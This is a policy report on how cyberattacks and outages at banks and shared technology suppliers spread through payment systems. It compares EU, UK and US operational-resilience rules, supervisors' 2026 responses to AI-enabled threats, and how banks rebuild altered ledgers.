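*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) illustrates how one bank's missed payment can leave other banks short. A bank has $50 in reserves, expects $100 from each of two other banks, and owes $200 to a third. If one of the two cannot send its $100, the bank has only $150 and is $50 short. It can borrow the $50 or delay its own payment, but a delay may leave the third bank short too.

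Even in normal times, banks have a reason to delay payments. Galbiati and Soramäki (2007), in *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems*, point out that a bank can fund a payment from its own reserves, from central bank credit or from money it has just received from other banks. A bank that wants to save on the cost of the first two holds back its own payments until incoming ones arrive, which delays the next bank's payments.

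#### A simulated attack on one large bank

Eisenbach and colleagues tried to measure how far such a failure could spread. For each business day of 2018, they took the Fedwire payments and removed those sent by one of the five most active banks, but kept the payments it received. They assumed that all the other banks paid as they actually had that day, then recalculated each bank's reserves at the close. They called a bank "impaired" if its reserves ended unusually low for that bank, more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

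On average, about 6% of institutions became impaired. These included some of the largest, so together they held 38% of bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. Much of that share came from one giant bank failing to pay another.

The 38% is for an attack on one bank. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated an attack on each of the five separately, not on all five together, and averaged the results. Some later summaries are unclear about this, perhaps because the working paper's abstract has the phrase "any of the five most active U.S. banks", which is easy to misread. The published version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee's *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), uses the clearer phrase "one of the five most active banks" and gives an average of 31% of the network.

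In both figures, an impaired bank is one that is short of reserves for a day. The Federal Reserve can lend to such a bank, so the figures don't mean that a third of the banking system would fail. The danger is greater if the attacker has destroyed records and the missing payments never arrive. For the worst-affected 5% of impaired banks, the shortfall would then equal at least 37% of their core capital, which absorbs losses.

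Eisenbach and colleagues also modeled how the other banks might react. In this version, a bank stops paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceed its incoming ones by more than they ever did in 2018. The share of banks impaired rose by only about 1%. But excluding the attacked bank, the unmade payments were worth about three-quarters of an average day's US economic output. Transfers between financial firms made up most of that amount, but some of it would be wages and suppliers' bills.

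The average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion on the first day of an attack to about $1 trillion by the fifth. An attack also does more damage when markets are already under stress. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, estimated that an attack on one of the five largest banks would have done about 50% more damage in February and March 2020, after the pandemic had unsettled markets.

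Two further exercises examined shared suppliers. In one, Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' client lists to simulate an outage at every bank that depended on a particular data and systems company. On average, banks holding 60% of assets became impaired. That figure appears to include the company's own clients, so it is not directly comparable with the 38%.

In the other, they looked for groups of small banks, each with under $10 billion in assets, that could impair one of the top five by failing together. They found such a group on 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, and it took 24 banks on average. Core processors serve far more small banks than that, but an accidental outage is unlikely to hit the particular banks needed on a day when their failure would impair a top-five bank.

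#### A real attack on a payments supplier

The simulation leaves out anything the attacked bank could do to get payments moving again. Kotidis and Schreft used confidential Federal Reserve records to study a cyberattack in which banks had such options. The attack lasted several days and hit a company that provided core banking services. They did not disclose the company's name or the dates.

When the company discovered the intruder, it took its own systems offline, which cut more than 50 banks and credit unions off from their usual connection to Fedwire. They could not switch to another supplier, because rival systems don't work together and moving between them is slow and expensive. They could still enter payments by hand on a website or telephone the Federal Reserve, which normally takes three payments per call. Both methods required staff with prior authorisation, and some banks were slow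 to start using them. On the first day of the attack, 74% of the affected institutions sent at least one payment, compared with the 93% expected on a normal day.

The affected banks sent 81% fewer payments that day than on the same day a week earlier. Kotidis and Schreft estimate a smaller effect, a fall of 33% in the number of payments and 46% in their value. Their estimate averages over pairs of sending and receiving banks, and compares the company's clients with banks that did not use it.

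As the theory predicts, cash built up at the client banks, which could not send it out. Their reserves rose by 16% relative to other banks' during the attack, and the banks that normally received money from them ran short. Smaller banks in that position tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Larger ones borrowed in the market, and the largest drew on their reserves. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, which gave banks time to catch up and largely stopped the shortage from spreading to more banks.

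The attack disrupted only 0.32% of the value on Fedwire on its worst day, and would have disrupted 0.7% without the manual workarounds. These are shares of payments, whereas Eisenbach and colleagues' 38% is the share of bank assets held by banks left short of cash. The bigger difference is in which banks lost the ability to pay. None of the largest US banks used the company that was attacked, and ten banks account for about 60% of Fedwire payments.

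In the published version, *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) add that large banks coped better. Their evidence is reassuring about an attack on a single supplier to mid-sized banks when the Federal Reserve is working normally and staff are available to enter payments by hand. It is much less informative about an attack that hits several suppliers in the same week, which AI makes easier to attempt.

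### Four failures compared

Most large failures at shared providers have been accidents. Of the four below, only the one at C-Edge, an Indian company that runs banking systems for small local banks, began with an attack.

| Event | What failed | How long it lasted | Banks hit | What customers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A faulty update to security software | Withdrawn after 78 minutes, but repairs took days | Scattered banks in many countries, with minor trouble at ten banks and finance companies in India | Some apps, transfers and card payments failed, mostly for hours |
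| C-Edge, 31 July 2024 | Ransomware at a core supplier | About a day | Nearly 300 | Phone payments and cash machine withdrawals stopped |
| Amazon cloud, 20 October 2025 | An error in an internal address directory in Virginia | About 15 hours | Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, along with payment apps such as Venmo | Trouble logging in and paying for part of the day |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November 2026 | A technical fault at one very large bank | Still under repair that evening | Chase, and banks exchanging payments with it | Slow transfers and delayed Zelle payments |

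The CrowdStrike failure had the widest reach. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of the world's total. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew it, but computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 97% of the affected computers were working again six days later. For most bank customers the failure was a modest nuisance, because it crashed only some of a bank's computers.

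By contrast, the banks C-Edge served handled only about 0.5% of India's retail payments, but their customers lost service almost completely. The ransomware did not cause all of this directly. India's national payments operator cut C-Edge off from its network to keep the infection from spreading, and reconnected it the next day after a security review. The supplier in Kotidis and Schreft's study disconnected itself. In both cases, disconnecting the supplier contained the attack but also stopped payments, and a supplier with many clients has to decide quickly whether containment is worth that disruption.

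Amazon's outage happened because two automated programs interfered with each other and left a blank entry in the directory through which computers find a widely used database. This fault across the Atlantic caused trouble for customers of British banks, which suggests that a bank can depend on a distant data centre without its customers, or even much of its staff, knowing.

The Chase failure, the most prominent case of 2026 so far, affected customers of other banks although it did not start at a shared supplier. Salina Post's *New details* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the trouble as centred on Chase's customers and on people at other banks trying to send them money or receive it from them. U.S. Bank said its own systems were not directly affected but that Zelle payments might be late. The company that runs Zelle said its network was fully operational. Chase is so large that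 other banks are in effect its clients, so their customers could see payments stall even though their own bank and the payment network were working.

None of these outages lasted more than about a day for most bank customers, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a core processor serving hundreds of banks were down for a week.

### Is a large provider better defended?

Defenders of banks' reliance on shared providers argue that large providers protect small banks better than those banks could protect themselves. This argument has considerable merit. As Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge, a company with hundreds of clients can spread the cost of good security across all of them.

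Suppose each of the four providers in the invented country is four times as safe as a small bank, with a 0.25% chance of a serious outage each year. The expected number of banks that go down falls from 10 a year to 2.5, so the typical customer is better off. But there is still a 1% chance each year that 250 banks go down at once, which would practically never happen if the banks were independent. To cut that chance to 0.1%, each provider would have to be about 40 times as safe as a small bank.

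AI strengthens the case for large providers in one way. The calculation assumes that 1,000 banks with separate systems would fail independently, but automated attacks make that less believable. The intruders in South Korea got into 16 financial firms within about two weeks without needing to bring down a common supplier. Small banks that left their providers would still run Windows or Linux and need the same patches, with fewer people to install them.

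But AI also makes a provider a better target. Nagaraj and Lee argue that an attacker's payoff can grow with the provider's number of users while the cost of finding a flaw stays the same. They find that, under those conditions, the risk that diversification cannot remove rises as the provider gains users.

A provider may also have too little reason to spend on security. Kotidis and Schreft point out that its clients cannot easily see how good its defences are, and are unlikely to leave because switching is so costly. Each bank can also hope that some other client is doing the checking. Small US banks have complained about their weak position. American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked* describes a letter in which their trade association asked a federal regulator for better access to supervisors' information on core processors, partly so that banks could negotiate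 with them on better terms. (Some regulators can also examine such suppliers directly.)

The reply seems right about individual banks, since a small bank that moved its ledger in-house would probably make its own customers less safe. But it seems incomplete about the system, because the risk of a panic depends more on how many banks one fault can reach. A provider can reduce that number without losing clients by running the banks on separate systems, so that an intruder who gets into one does not get into all of them. It can also release updates in stages. If a provider with 250 banks installs each update at 10 of them first and waits a day, a faulty update takes down 10 banks instead of 250.

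Staged releases would have limited the CrowdStrike failure, and CrowdStrike later adopted them for updates of that kind. They are less suited to urgent security fixes, because banks that receive the patch later stay exposed longer while attackers study it.

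## What operational-resilience rules require of banks and their suppliers

CrowdStrike chose on its own to release its updates in stages. Whether a regulator could have pressed it to do so depends on the country, as do most of the rules on how long a bank may stay offline, whom it must notify and who checks its suppliers. These rules concern operational resilience, a bank's ability to keep its important services running through a disruption or restore them quickly. Older banking rules require banks to hold capital against losses and liquid assets against withdrawals, but these don't restore damaged records.

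### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms in the EU. Much of it covers what a bank must do before anything goes wrong. The board must approve a plan for managing technology risk and is accountable for it. The bank must keep an inventory of its systems and a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, test the systems behind its critical services every year, and write an exit plan for any supplier those services depend on. Supervisors also select the more important banks for a harder test at least once every three years, in which hired hackers attack the bank's live systems using real criminals' methods.

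When an incident happens, the bank first has to decide whether it is "major". An outage of a critical service usually qualifies if it crosses two of several thresholds, such as lasting more than two hours and affecting more than 10% of the customers who use the service. A malicious intrusion into such a service that could lead to a loss of data qualifies without any of the others. The bank then owes its supervisor three reports:

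- a first notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it
- a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice
- a final report within a month of the fuller one.

If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must also tell them without undue delay.

DORA lets each bank set its own recovery time for each function, with no fixed maximum, though supervisors can object if they find it too long. Each member state sets its own fines for banks that break the rules, so the penalty for the same failure varies by country.

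### British impact tolerances

The British rules focus on how long a disruption lasts. Since March 2022, a bank has had to list its important business services, such as cash withdrawals or sending a payment, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest disruption it may allow before the harm becomes intolerable. By 31 March 2025, it had to be able to stay within those tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. A bank may have two tolerances for one service because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is concerned with harm to customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) with danger to the bank or the financial system.

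A limit measured only in hours doesn't account for how much business an outage disrupts. A four-hour payments outage is a nuisance on a Sunday night but may hold up thousands of wages on the last Friday of the month. In October 2025 the regulators published examples of good practice, and Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) reports that the most mature firms had begun to measure the value and volume of disrupted business as well as how long the disruption lasted.

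Each bank sets its own tolerance, and customers generally never learn what it is. A family with rent due on Friday can't tell whether its bank plans to restore service within six hours or three days. A bank that exceeds its tolerance isn't automatically fined. The rules require it to be able to stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, so the bank and its regulator may later disagree about whether the actual event was worse than that.

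Fines also come late. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. The two regulators fined it £48.65 million under older rules in December 2022, more than four years later. Outages remained common while banks prepared for the new regime. In March 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures from nine large banks and building societies, which had at least 803 hours of unplanned outages between them in about two years.

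British banks have long had to tell their regulators immediately about a serious incident. In March 2026 the regulators announced stronger requirements for how firms prepare for, respond to and report disruptions, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). It says many incidents start deep in the supply chain rather than in a firm's own systems.

### American notices and examinations

The United States has no equivalent of DORA or the impact tolerance. Its best-known rule, in force since 2022, requires a bank to notify its main federal supervisor of any computer incident that has materially disrupted its services or is reasonably likely to. The bank must do this as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that such an incident has happened. A telephone call or an email is enough.

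A supplier has a separate duty to tell the affected banks as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted, or probably will disrupt, its services for four hours or more. It does not have to tell the supervisors, who hear about the incident from the banks.

Guidance from 2020 encourages the largest US banks to set a tolerance for disruption, much like the British one. But it creates no new legal requirement, and supervisors rely mostly on examinations, in which staff visit the bank, read its plans and tell it what to fix. Supervisors can also fine a bank whose controls were unsafe. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million over failures that preceded its 2019 data breach.

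### Two hours for payment systems

Payment and settlement systems have a stricter target. Under international principles that central banks and securities regulators agreed in 2012, they should plan to restore critical computers within two hours of a disruption and to complete settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances. In the United States, this is a binding rule for private payment and clearing systems designated as systemically important. EU law sets the same two-hour limit for clearing houses.

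The two-hour recovery target is easier to meet after a fire or a power cut, because a system can switch to a second site that holds the same data. It is harder to meet after an attack that corrupts data, since the second site may have copied the damage. In 2016, international bodies kept the target in their guidance but told operators to use judgement and not restart if that would make matters worse. When the same bodies checked a sample of systems in 2022, they found a small number whose recovery plans fell short of the target for extreme cyberattacks, and called this a serious concern.

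Even a simple hardware fault, with no attack involved, can cause a payment system to miss the target. On 27 February 2025, such a fault stopped the eurozone's main system for settling large payments for most of a working day and delayed some wages and benefits.

The Bank of England uses a looser limit for the British system as a whole, under which critical payments should arrive by the end of the day they are due. This limit may be more useful to customers, since a salary that arrives at 9 pm instead of 9 am causes some anxiety but rarely a missed rent payment.

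### Who can give orders to a supplier

All three jurisdictions hold the bank responsible for what its suppliers do. But a small bank can't force Amazon or Fiserv to change anything, so the EU and the UK now oversee some suppliers directly.

In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical third parties, naming 19 companies. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, along with IBM, SAP, several telecoms and data-centre companies, and FIS, one of the three large American core processors. It does not include Fiserv, Jack Henry or CrowdStrike.

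One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each company. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. DORA specifically allows recommendations on how a supplier rolls out patches and updates, so an overseer could recommend that a supplier on the list release them in stages. The supplier has 60 days to agree or explain why not. If it refuses, the overseer can publish the refusal, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

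Fines on suppliers are for obstruction, such as withholding documents or refusing an inspection. They can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day the obstruction continues, for up to six months. A hypothetical supplier with annual turnover of $100 billion could be fined about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months.

The British regime covers fewer companies, starting on 13 July 2026 with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury decides which companies to include, generally on the regulators' recommendation, and must consult each company first (HM Treasury, 2024). The cloud outage of October 2025 added to the case for acting, and Morrison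 Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) treats it as a demonstration of how deeply British finance depends on a few providers.

The four companies must manage risks to the services they sell to British financial firms, and keep regulators and clients informed during a major incident. Regulators can now impose enforceable duties on the companies themselves to test their resilience, report incidents and hand over information (Thomas, 2026, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). If a company disobeys, the regulators can publicly censure it or restrict its sales to financial firms, but they can't fine it.

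A ban on sales is a severe penalty, but it is hard to believe that regulators would impose one. If half the country's banks run on one cloud, forcing them off it would cause the disruption the rules exist to prevent. The EU's last resort, making banks stop using a service, has the same problem. Supervisors probably have more influence through inspections and the threat of publicity, and the largest suppliers already have commercial reasons to keep banks happy.

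American supervisors have had power over suppliers for much longer. A 1962 law lets them examine a company that performs banking services for a bank as if the bank were doing the work itself. The agencies jointly examine the largest core processors and share the results with client banks. After flooding from Hurricane Sandy knocked out a Jack Henry processing centre in 2012, three federal agencies made the company sign a formal agreement to improve its disaster recovery.

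US supervision covers the core processors, which hold the ledgers of most small banks, while the UK list contains only cloud and technology companies. But US supervisors publish neither a list of the suppliers they examine nor much about what they find, which makes their work hard to judge. The federal regulator of credit unions, the member-owned institutions that do much of what small banks do, lost its power to examine suppliers at the end of 2001. In November 2023, ransomware at one technology supplier caused outages at about 60 credit unions.

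| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice to supervisors | 4 hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, at most 24 hours after it learns of it | Immediately | At most 36 hours after the bank determines that a serious incident has happened |
| Limit on a bank outage | Recovery time that the bank sets | Impact tolerance that the bank sets | Guidance only |
| Suppliers under direct oversight | 19 on the first list | 4 | No public list, but includes large core processors |
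| Main threat against a supplier | Daily fines for obstruction; banks told to leave | Public censure; limits on sales | Formal agreements and orders |

### One attack against three clocks

Suppose three sister banks, one in the EU, one in the UK and one in the United States, all rent their ledgers from the same supplier. The UK bank has set an impact tolerance of 48 hours for access to accounts. An intruder gets into the supplier's network early on a Monday. (All times are on one clock, to keep the sums simple.)

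| Time | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 01:00 | The intruder logs in with a stolen password | No notice, because nobody knows |
| Monday 03:00 | An alarm goes off and the supplier's staff investigate | Still no notice |
| Monday 05:00 | The supplier shuts down the ledgers, expects a long outage and phones all three banks | The supplier has met its US duty to warn clients; the EU bank's 24-hour limit and the UK bank's 48 hours begin |
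| Monday 06:30 | Customers find they can't see their balances | |
| Monday 07:00 | The UK bank calls its regulators | It has met the duty to tell them immediately, or nearly so |
| Monday 09:00 | The EU bank classifies the incident as major | It has until 13:00 to send its first notice |
| Monday 11:00 | The US bank determines that the incident is serious enough to report | It has until 23:00 on Tuesday |
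| Wednesday 05:00 | | The UK bank's 48 hours run out |
| Thursday 13:00 | | The EU bank's fuller report is due, if it sent the first at the deadline |

Customers notice at 06:30, before any bank has notified a supervisor. If the US bank takes all the time the rule allows, its customers will have been locked out for 42 hours by the time it notifies its supervisor. In practice the supervisor would hear much sooner, because a large outage would be in the news by breakfast and most banks would telephone anyway. The rule matters more when customers can't see the attack, such as when an intruder is inside a bank whose services still work.

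The duties that help before 06:30 are those the banks and their supplier carried out months earlier, because it is too late to start on them by the time a supervisor reads the first notice. If the supplier had required a second proof of identity at login, the stolen password might have been useless. Keeping its clients on separate systems might have meant it had to shut down only one system. A bank that had rehearsed running without its ledger might be able to let customers withdraw a limited amount of cash.

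Early notice can still limit the damage to others. In the real attack on a payments supplier that Kotidis and Schreft studied, the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open late so that banks could catch up. It could hardly have done so without knowing about the attack's effects. A supervisor that hears from three banks within an hour can also guess that they share a supplier and warn the supplier's other clients.

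If an intruder changes balances for three weeks without causing an outage, no reporting deadline starts until someone notices. The EU's deadlines run from when the bank becomes aware of the incident or decides it is major, and the American deadline runs from a similar decision. These rules encourage banks to report known problems quickly, but do nothing by themselves to shorten the time it takes to find them. Attackers who use AI gain most from that interval. Even the four-hour notice was designed for slower attacks. The ESRB warned in June 2026 that the time for responding had shrunk from days to minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*.

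### What the tests have found

In 2024, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, ran a cyber stress test on 109 of them to see whether their recovery plans would work. The scenario assumed that every preventive measure had failed and that the attack had badly damaged the database of each bank's core system. All the banks answered a questionnaire about how they would respond, and 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery and show the evidence to supervisors who visited them.

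The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It did not publish a pass mark or a ranking, so an outsider can't say how many would have met their own recovery times. Two years later some of the problems were still there. In a letter to the banks, Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, told them to deal without delay with open findings, including those from the 2024 test. (Claudia Buch chairs the ECB's supervisory board.)

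*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review of the banks it supervises found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The scores are more telling than the 92%, because supervisors who look hard at any large bank will probably find something to improve. They are also more recent evidence than the 2024 test, but they measure the quality of a bank's controls, not whether it can rebuild a ledger on a given weekend.

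In its 2022 test, the Bank of England asked firms that had volunteered to deal with corrupted data in retail payments and see whether they could still complete payments by the end of the day. The test highlighted that if a bank can't trust its records, meeting this target may spread errors to other banks, and waiting may be safer. Missing the deadline for this reason is arguably the right decision, but it still leaves the bank's customers without their money.

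Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will add threats from advanced AI to its next operational resilience stress test, in 2027. The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how the financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several simultaneous cyber incidents.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's annual stress test measures whether large banks would have enough capital after a severe recession. It includes some losses from operational failures but doesn't require banks to restore their systems. Industry exercises come closer to a real outage. In 2023, the seventh exercise in the Quantum Dawn series, run by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks, rehearsed the loss of a critical third party. These exercises improve coordination because people learn whom to call, but they are a poor measure of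 technical recovery because participants discuss what they would do while their own systems keep running.

In 2024 the ECB tested 109 banks against the same disaster, but each bank responded separately, so the test could not show what would happen if all of them needed help in the same week. The Bank of England's planned exercise does assume simultaneous incidents, but it examines the authorities and not the repair work inside banks. Quantum Dawn rehearsed the start of a weeks-long loss of a supplier. Neither the ECB's 2024 test nor the Bank of England's 2022 test assumed such a loss, although a bank's written exit plan would matter most in that scenario.

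### What supervisors asked for in 2026

The ECB made the most specific demand about AI. On 7 July 2026 it wrote to the chief executives of all the banks it supervises directly, of which there are 110 according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October that set out resources, named responsibilities and dates. The letter also applies to the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

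Buch's letter presents AI as a lasting change that speeds up and enlarges existing risks, not as a new kind of risk. It tells banks to identify their systems, including open-source components inside other programs, then repair those exposed to the internet before internal ones. Banks should prepare for larger, more frequent batches of patches and hire enough people to install them. The letter also tells them to check whether their suppliers can patch as quickly, because a bank remains "fully accountable" for outsourced services.

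Over the longer term, the ECB wants banks to assume that intruders will get in. It wants them to divide their networks into small compartments, replace software that its makers no longer support, and rehearse for fast attacks on many systems at once, including the loss of a cloud provider.

Some of these demands conflict, since faster patching raises the risk of an outage. The letter asks for procedures that allow quick repairs "while maintaining operational stability", but it leaves each bank to find the balance. The ECB freed some staff time by postponing its annual technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, and it offered to consider adjusting other supervisory work case by case.

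The ECB's letter rests on DORA's existing requirements, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains, so a bank that ignored it could face action under those requirements. The letter itself contains no threat of a penalty and no standard for an acceptable plan. The ECB intends to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. That comparison could be more useful than any single plan, because it might show that dozens of banks are relying on the same supplier's promise to patch quickly.

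In early December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for European authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

#### British guidance without new rules

British regulators have mostly explained how existing rules apply. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA (2026) issued a joint statement that brought together earlier advice on advanced AI without adding new expectations. On 19 November the regulators published draft guidance on cyber resilience, open for comment until 26 February 2027. The draft clarifies how current requirements apply to cyber risk and is aimed mainly at banks, building societies and insurers (Shepherd, 2026, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*).

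A separate, non-binding document on AI came out the same day. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), it recommends that firms monitor their weaknesses continuously rather than check for them at intervals, starting with systems that face the outside world. It encourages automatic patching that doesn't interrupt a service, where feasible. It also warns that an AI tool can give different answers when it examines the same system twice, so people must check its findings and be able to overrule it.

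In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected advanced AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. Incident reports are also rising. In October 2026 the FCA received its second-highest monthly number in five years, 52% above the peak of the previous 18 months. Better reporting may explain some of this, but it is unlikely to explain all of a rise that large in the same month as the Korean attacks.

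The Bank has since set up a Systemic Resilience Council, which first met on 2 December. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) reports that the Bank urged lenders at the meeting to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption.

#### Korea and the United States

After the October intrusions, South Korea's Financial Services Commission said it would review security across the sector and pursue reforms that hold chief executives and boards more responsible. Its secretary general, Shin Jin-chang, called it "deeply troubling" that firms still failed to meet basic requirements despite repeated warnings, including after a large breach at Lotte Card in 2025. Park reports that the weaknesses were relatively common among payment companies and online investment firms.

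Those warnings are a reason to doubt that more guidance would have helped. Korean firms knew they were supposed to install updates, but many had not. Making an executive personally answerable may work better, because it gives someone who controls a budget a reason to care. It could also make executives slower to admit an incident, unless the rules credit them for reporting promptly.

When the ECB wrote to its banks, American supervisors had made no comparable demand. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, described the letter as a preview of what US supervisors might eventually ask for. US supervision had generally been moving in the opposite direction. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve formal criticisms for problems that could materially harm a bank's finances, so that examiners would spend less time on process. A cyber weakness serious enough to stop a bank's core business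 could still qualify. Slow patching that had not yet caused trouble, which is what the European letter is about, would be harder to criticize formally.

US examiners can still press individual banks, but that work is confidential. Without published demands, depositors and other banks have little evidence beyond officials' assurances that the system is sound.

### The complaint about overlapping duties

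Banks complain, with some justification, that incident reporting takes staff away from security and that regulators ask for the same facts several times. A bank in the EU that loses customer data in an outage must notify its financial supervisor under DORA and, within 72 hours, its data protection authority. A New York state-chartered bank has 36 hours to notify its federal supervisor and 72 hours to notify its state supervisor. The rules also define reportable incidents differently, so lawyers have to work out which rules cover an incident while engineers are still trying to find the intruder.

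The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed its members and reported that their chief information security officers spent 30% to 50% of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners. The institute lobbies for fewer rules, and some of that time must go to work a careful bank would do anyway. Even so, writing three versions of one report on the first day of an attack takes a team away from restoring customers' accounts.

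In 2025 five American financial trade groups asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to repeal a 2023 rule requiring listed companies to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. They argued that publicity could help attackers during an incident. Banks also face the risk that depositors will first learn of an attack from a legal notice written for investors. But if a bank says nothing, its customers will probably hear about the attack from a less accurate source.

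Authorities have partly addressed the complaint. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published a common format for incident reports. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that firms report through a single entry point, whichever EU law applies. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the FCA, said in November that "our response shouldn't always be more rules". British and EU authorities have also agreed to share information on suppliers that both oversee.

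Merging the forms need not weaken the duties. One notice could go to every authority at once, with a first version of perhaps five lines. Cutting the tests and supplier inspections would be a worse way to reduce the burden, since they strengthen banks and suppliers before an attack.

### Rules that work for one bank at a time

Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) describes the existing frameworks as conceptually sound even for attacks at the speed and scale that AI allows, since they already require the controls that would limit the damage. But regulators designed them with slower, less automated attackers in mind, so the paper recommends that they update the assumptions and scenarios rather than write a new regime. For example, the hired hackers who test a bank should be able to imitate an attacker with a model as capable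 as Mythos.

The argument for this view is that the better rules apply whatever the cause of a disruption. An impact tolerance of 24 hours covers a flood, a criminal, a faulty patch or an AI agent that nobody had imagined when the bank chose the number. A rule that listed approved security products would be out of date in months. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), from the DFSA, the financial regulator of Dubai's international financial centre, likewise describes existing frameworks for cybersecurity and suppliers as still relevant.

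Such rules do not address the risk that banks will all need the same help on the same day. Suppose 40 banks have all hired the same recovery company, which has five teams, and each team takes three days to restore a bank. Every bank has tested its plan, found that it would be back in three days, and set a tolerance of four days. Each plan would work if only one bank were attacked. If all 40 are attacked at once, the company can restore only five banks every three days. The first five meet their tolerance, the other 35 miss it, and the last group is restored on day 24.

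Several banks' plans may rely on the same recovery company to help them first, a problem that supervisors would miss if they read each plan separately. Supervisors can ask how many clients each company has promised to help first, and tell some banks to make other arrangements.

Banco de España thinks a systemic run on liquidity would require simultaneous, severe and prolonged attacks on several banks or a widely used supplier. It regards isolated incidents as unlikely to threaten the system. None of the events of autumn 2026 met all three conditions. The Korean intrusions hit many firms within a fortnight but left payments running, and the American outages affected several large banks at once but were mostly short. This is somewhat reassuring, though Banco de España published its analysis in the spring, before either had happened.

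The rules seem well suited to handling trouble at one bank, and increasingly at one cloud provider. They are weakest when a shared core processor stays down for longer than its clients' plans allow. The UK has not designated any core processor, the EU's first list included one of the big three American processors, and US supervisors examine core processors but don't publish their findings. The Bank of England's planned exercise on simultaneous incidents and the ECB's comparison of its banks' plans are the two projects most likely to show how serious this weakness is.

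## How a bank's records and payments are restored after an attack

After an integrity attack, a bank needs more than working computers to reopen, because it no longer knows how much it owes each customer.

### Why altered records are the hardest case

A bank's second site copies each change to the ledger within seconds, including an intruder's false figures. Nightly backups go back further, but if an intruder has been altering balances for three weeks, the last 20 or so backups are wrong too. Many intruders look for the backups and delete them before doing anything noticeable.

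If the bank reopens with doubtful balances, it can correct some mistakes later, but others are hard to reverse. If the damaged ledger shows $30,000 for a customer who has $3,000, she can send $20,000 to another bank in seconds, and her own bank may have to sue to get it back. If the ledger shows $300 instead, her rent payment fails. With enough of these errors, neither the bank nor anyone it asks for a loan can be sure that it is solvent.

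The Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test used an attack of this type. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes an intruder who, with help from a malicious insider, changed payees' details at two firms at once to redirect payments. The firms detected the attack outside business hours, when fewer people were available to decide what to do. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has since added an exception to its target of completing payments by the end of the day, for cases in which waiting is safer. The test was a desktop exercise, so nobody had to rebuild a real database.

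### Rebuilding the ledger

The bank first disconnects the damaged systems to contain the attack. Reconnecting them takes longer because other banks will want evidence that the systems are clean. British firms have drawn up a common framework for reconnecting a firm after an attack.

Next, the bank looks for the most recent copy of the ledger that the intruder did not tamper with. Staff load an old copy onto fresh machines, scan it for malware and compare its balances with outside evidence, such as statements already sent to customers. If the bank has 30 nightly copies and each check takes four hours, working backwards from last night could take five days. But if every copy made after the intruder's first change is bad, staff can start in the middle and rule out about half the remaining copies with each check, which takes at most five checks, or 20 hours.

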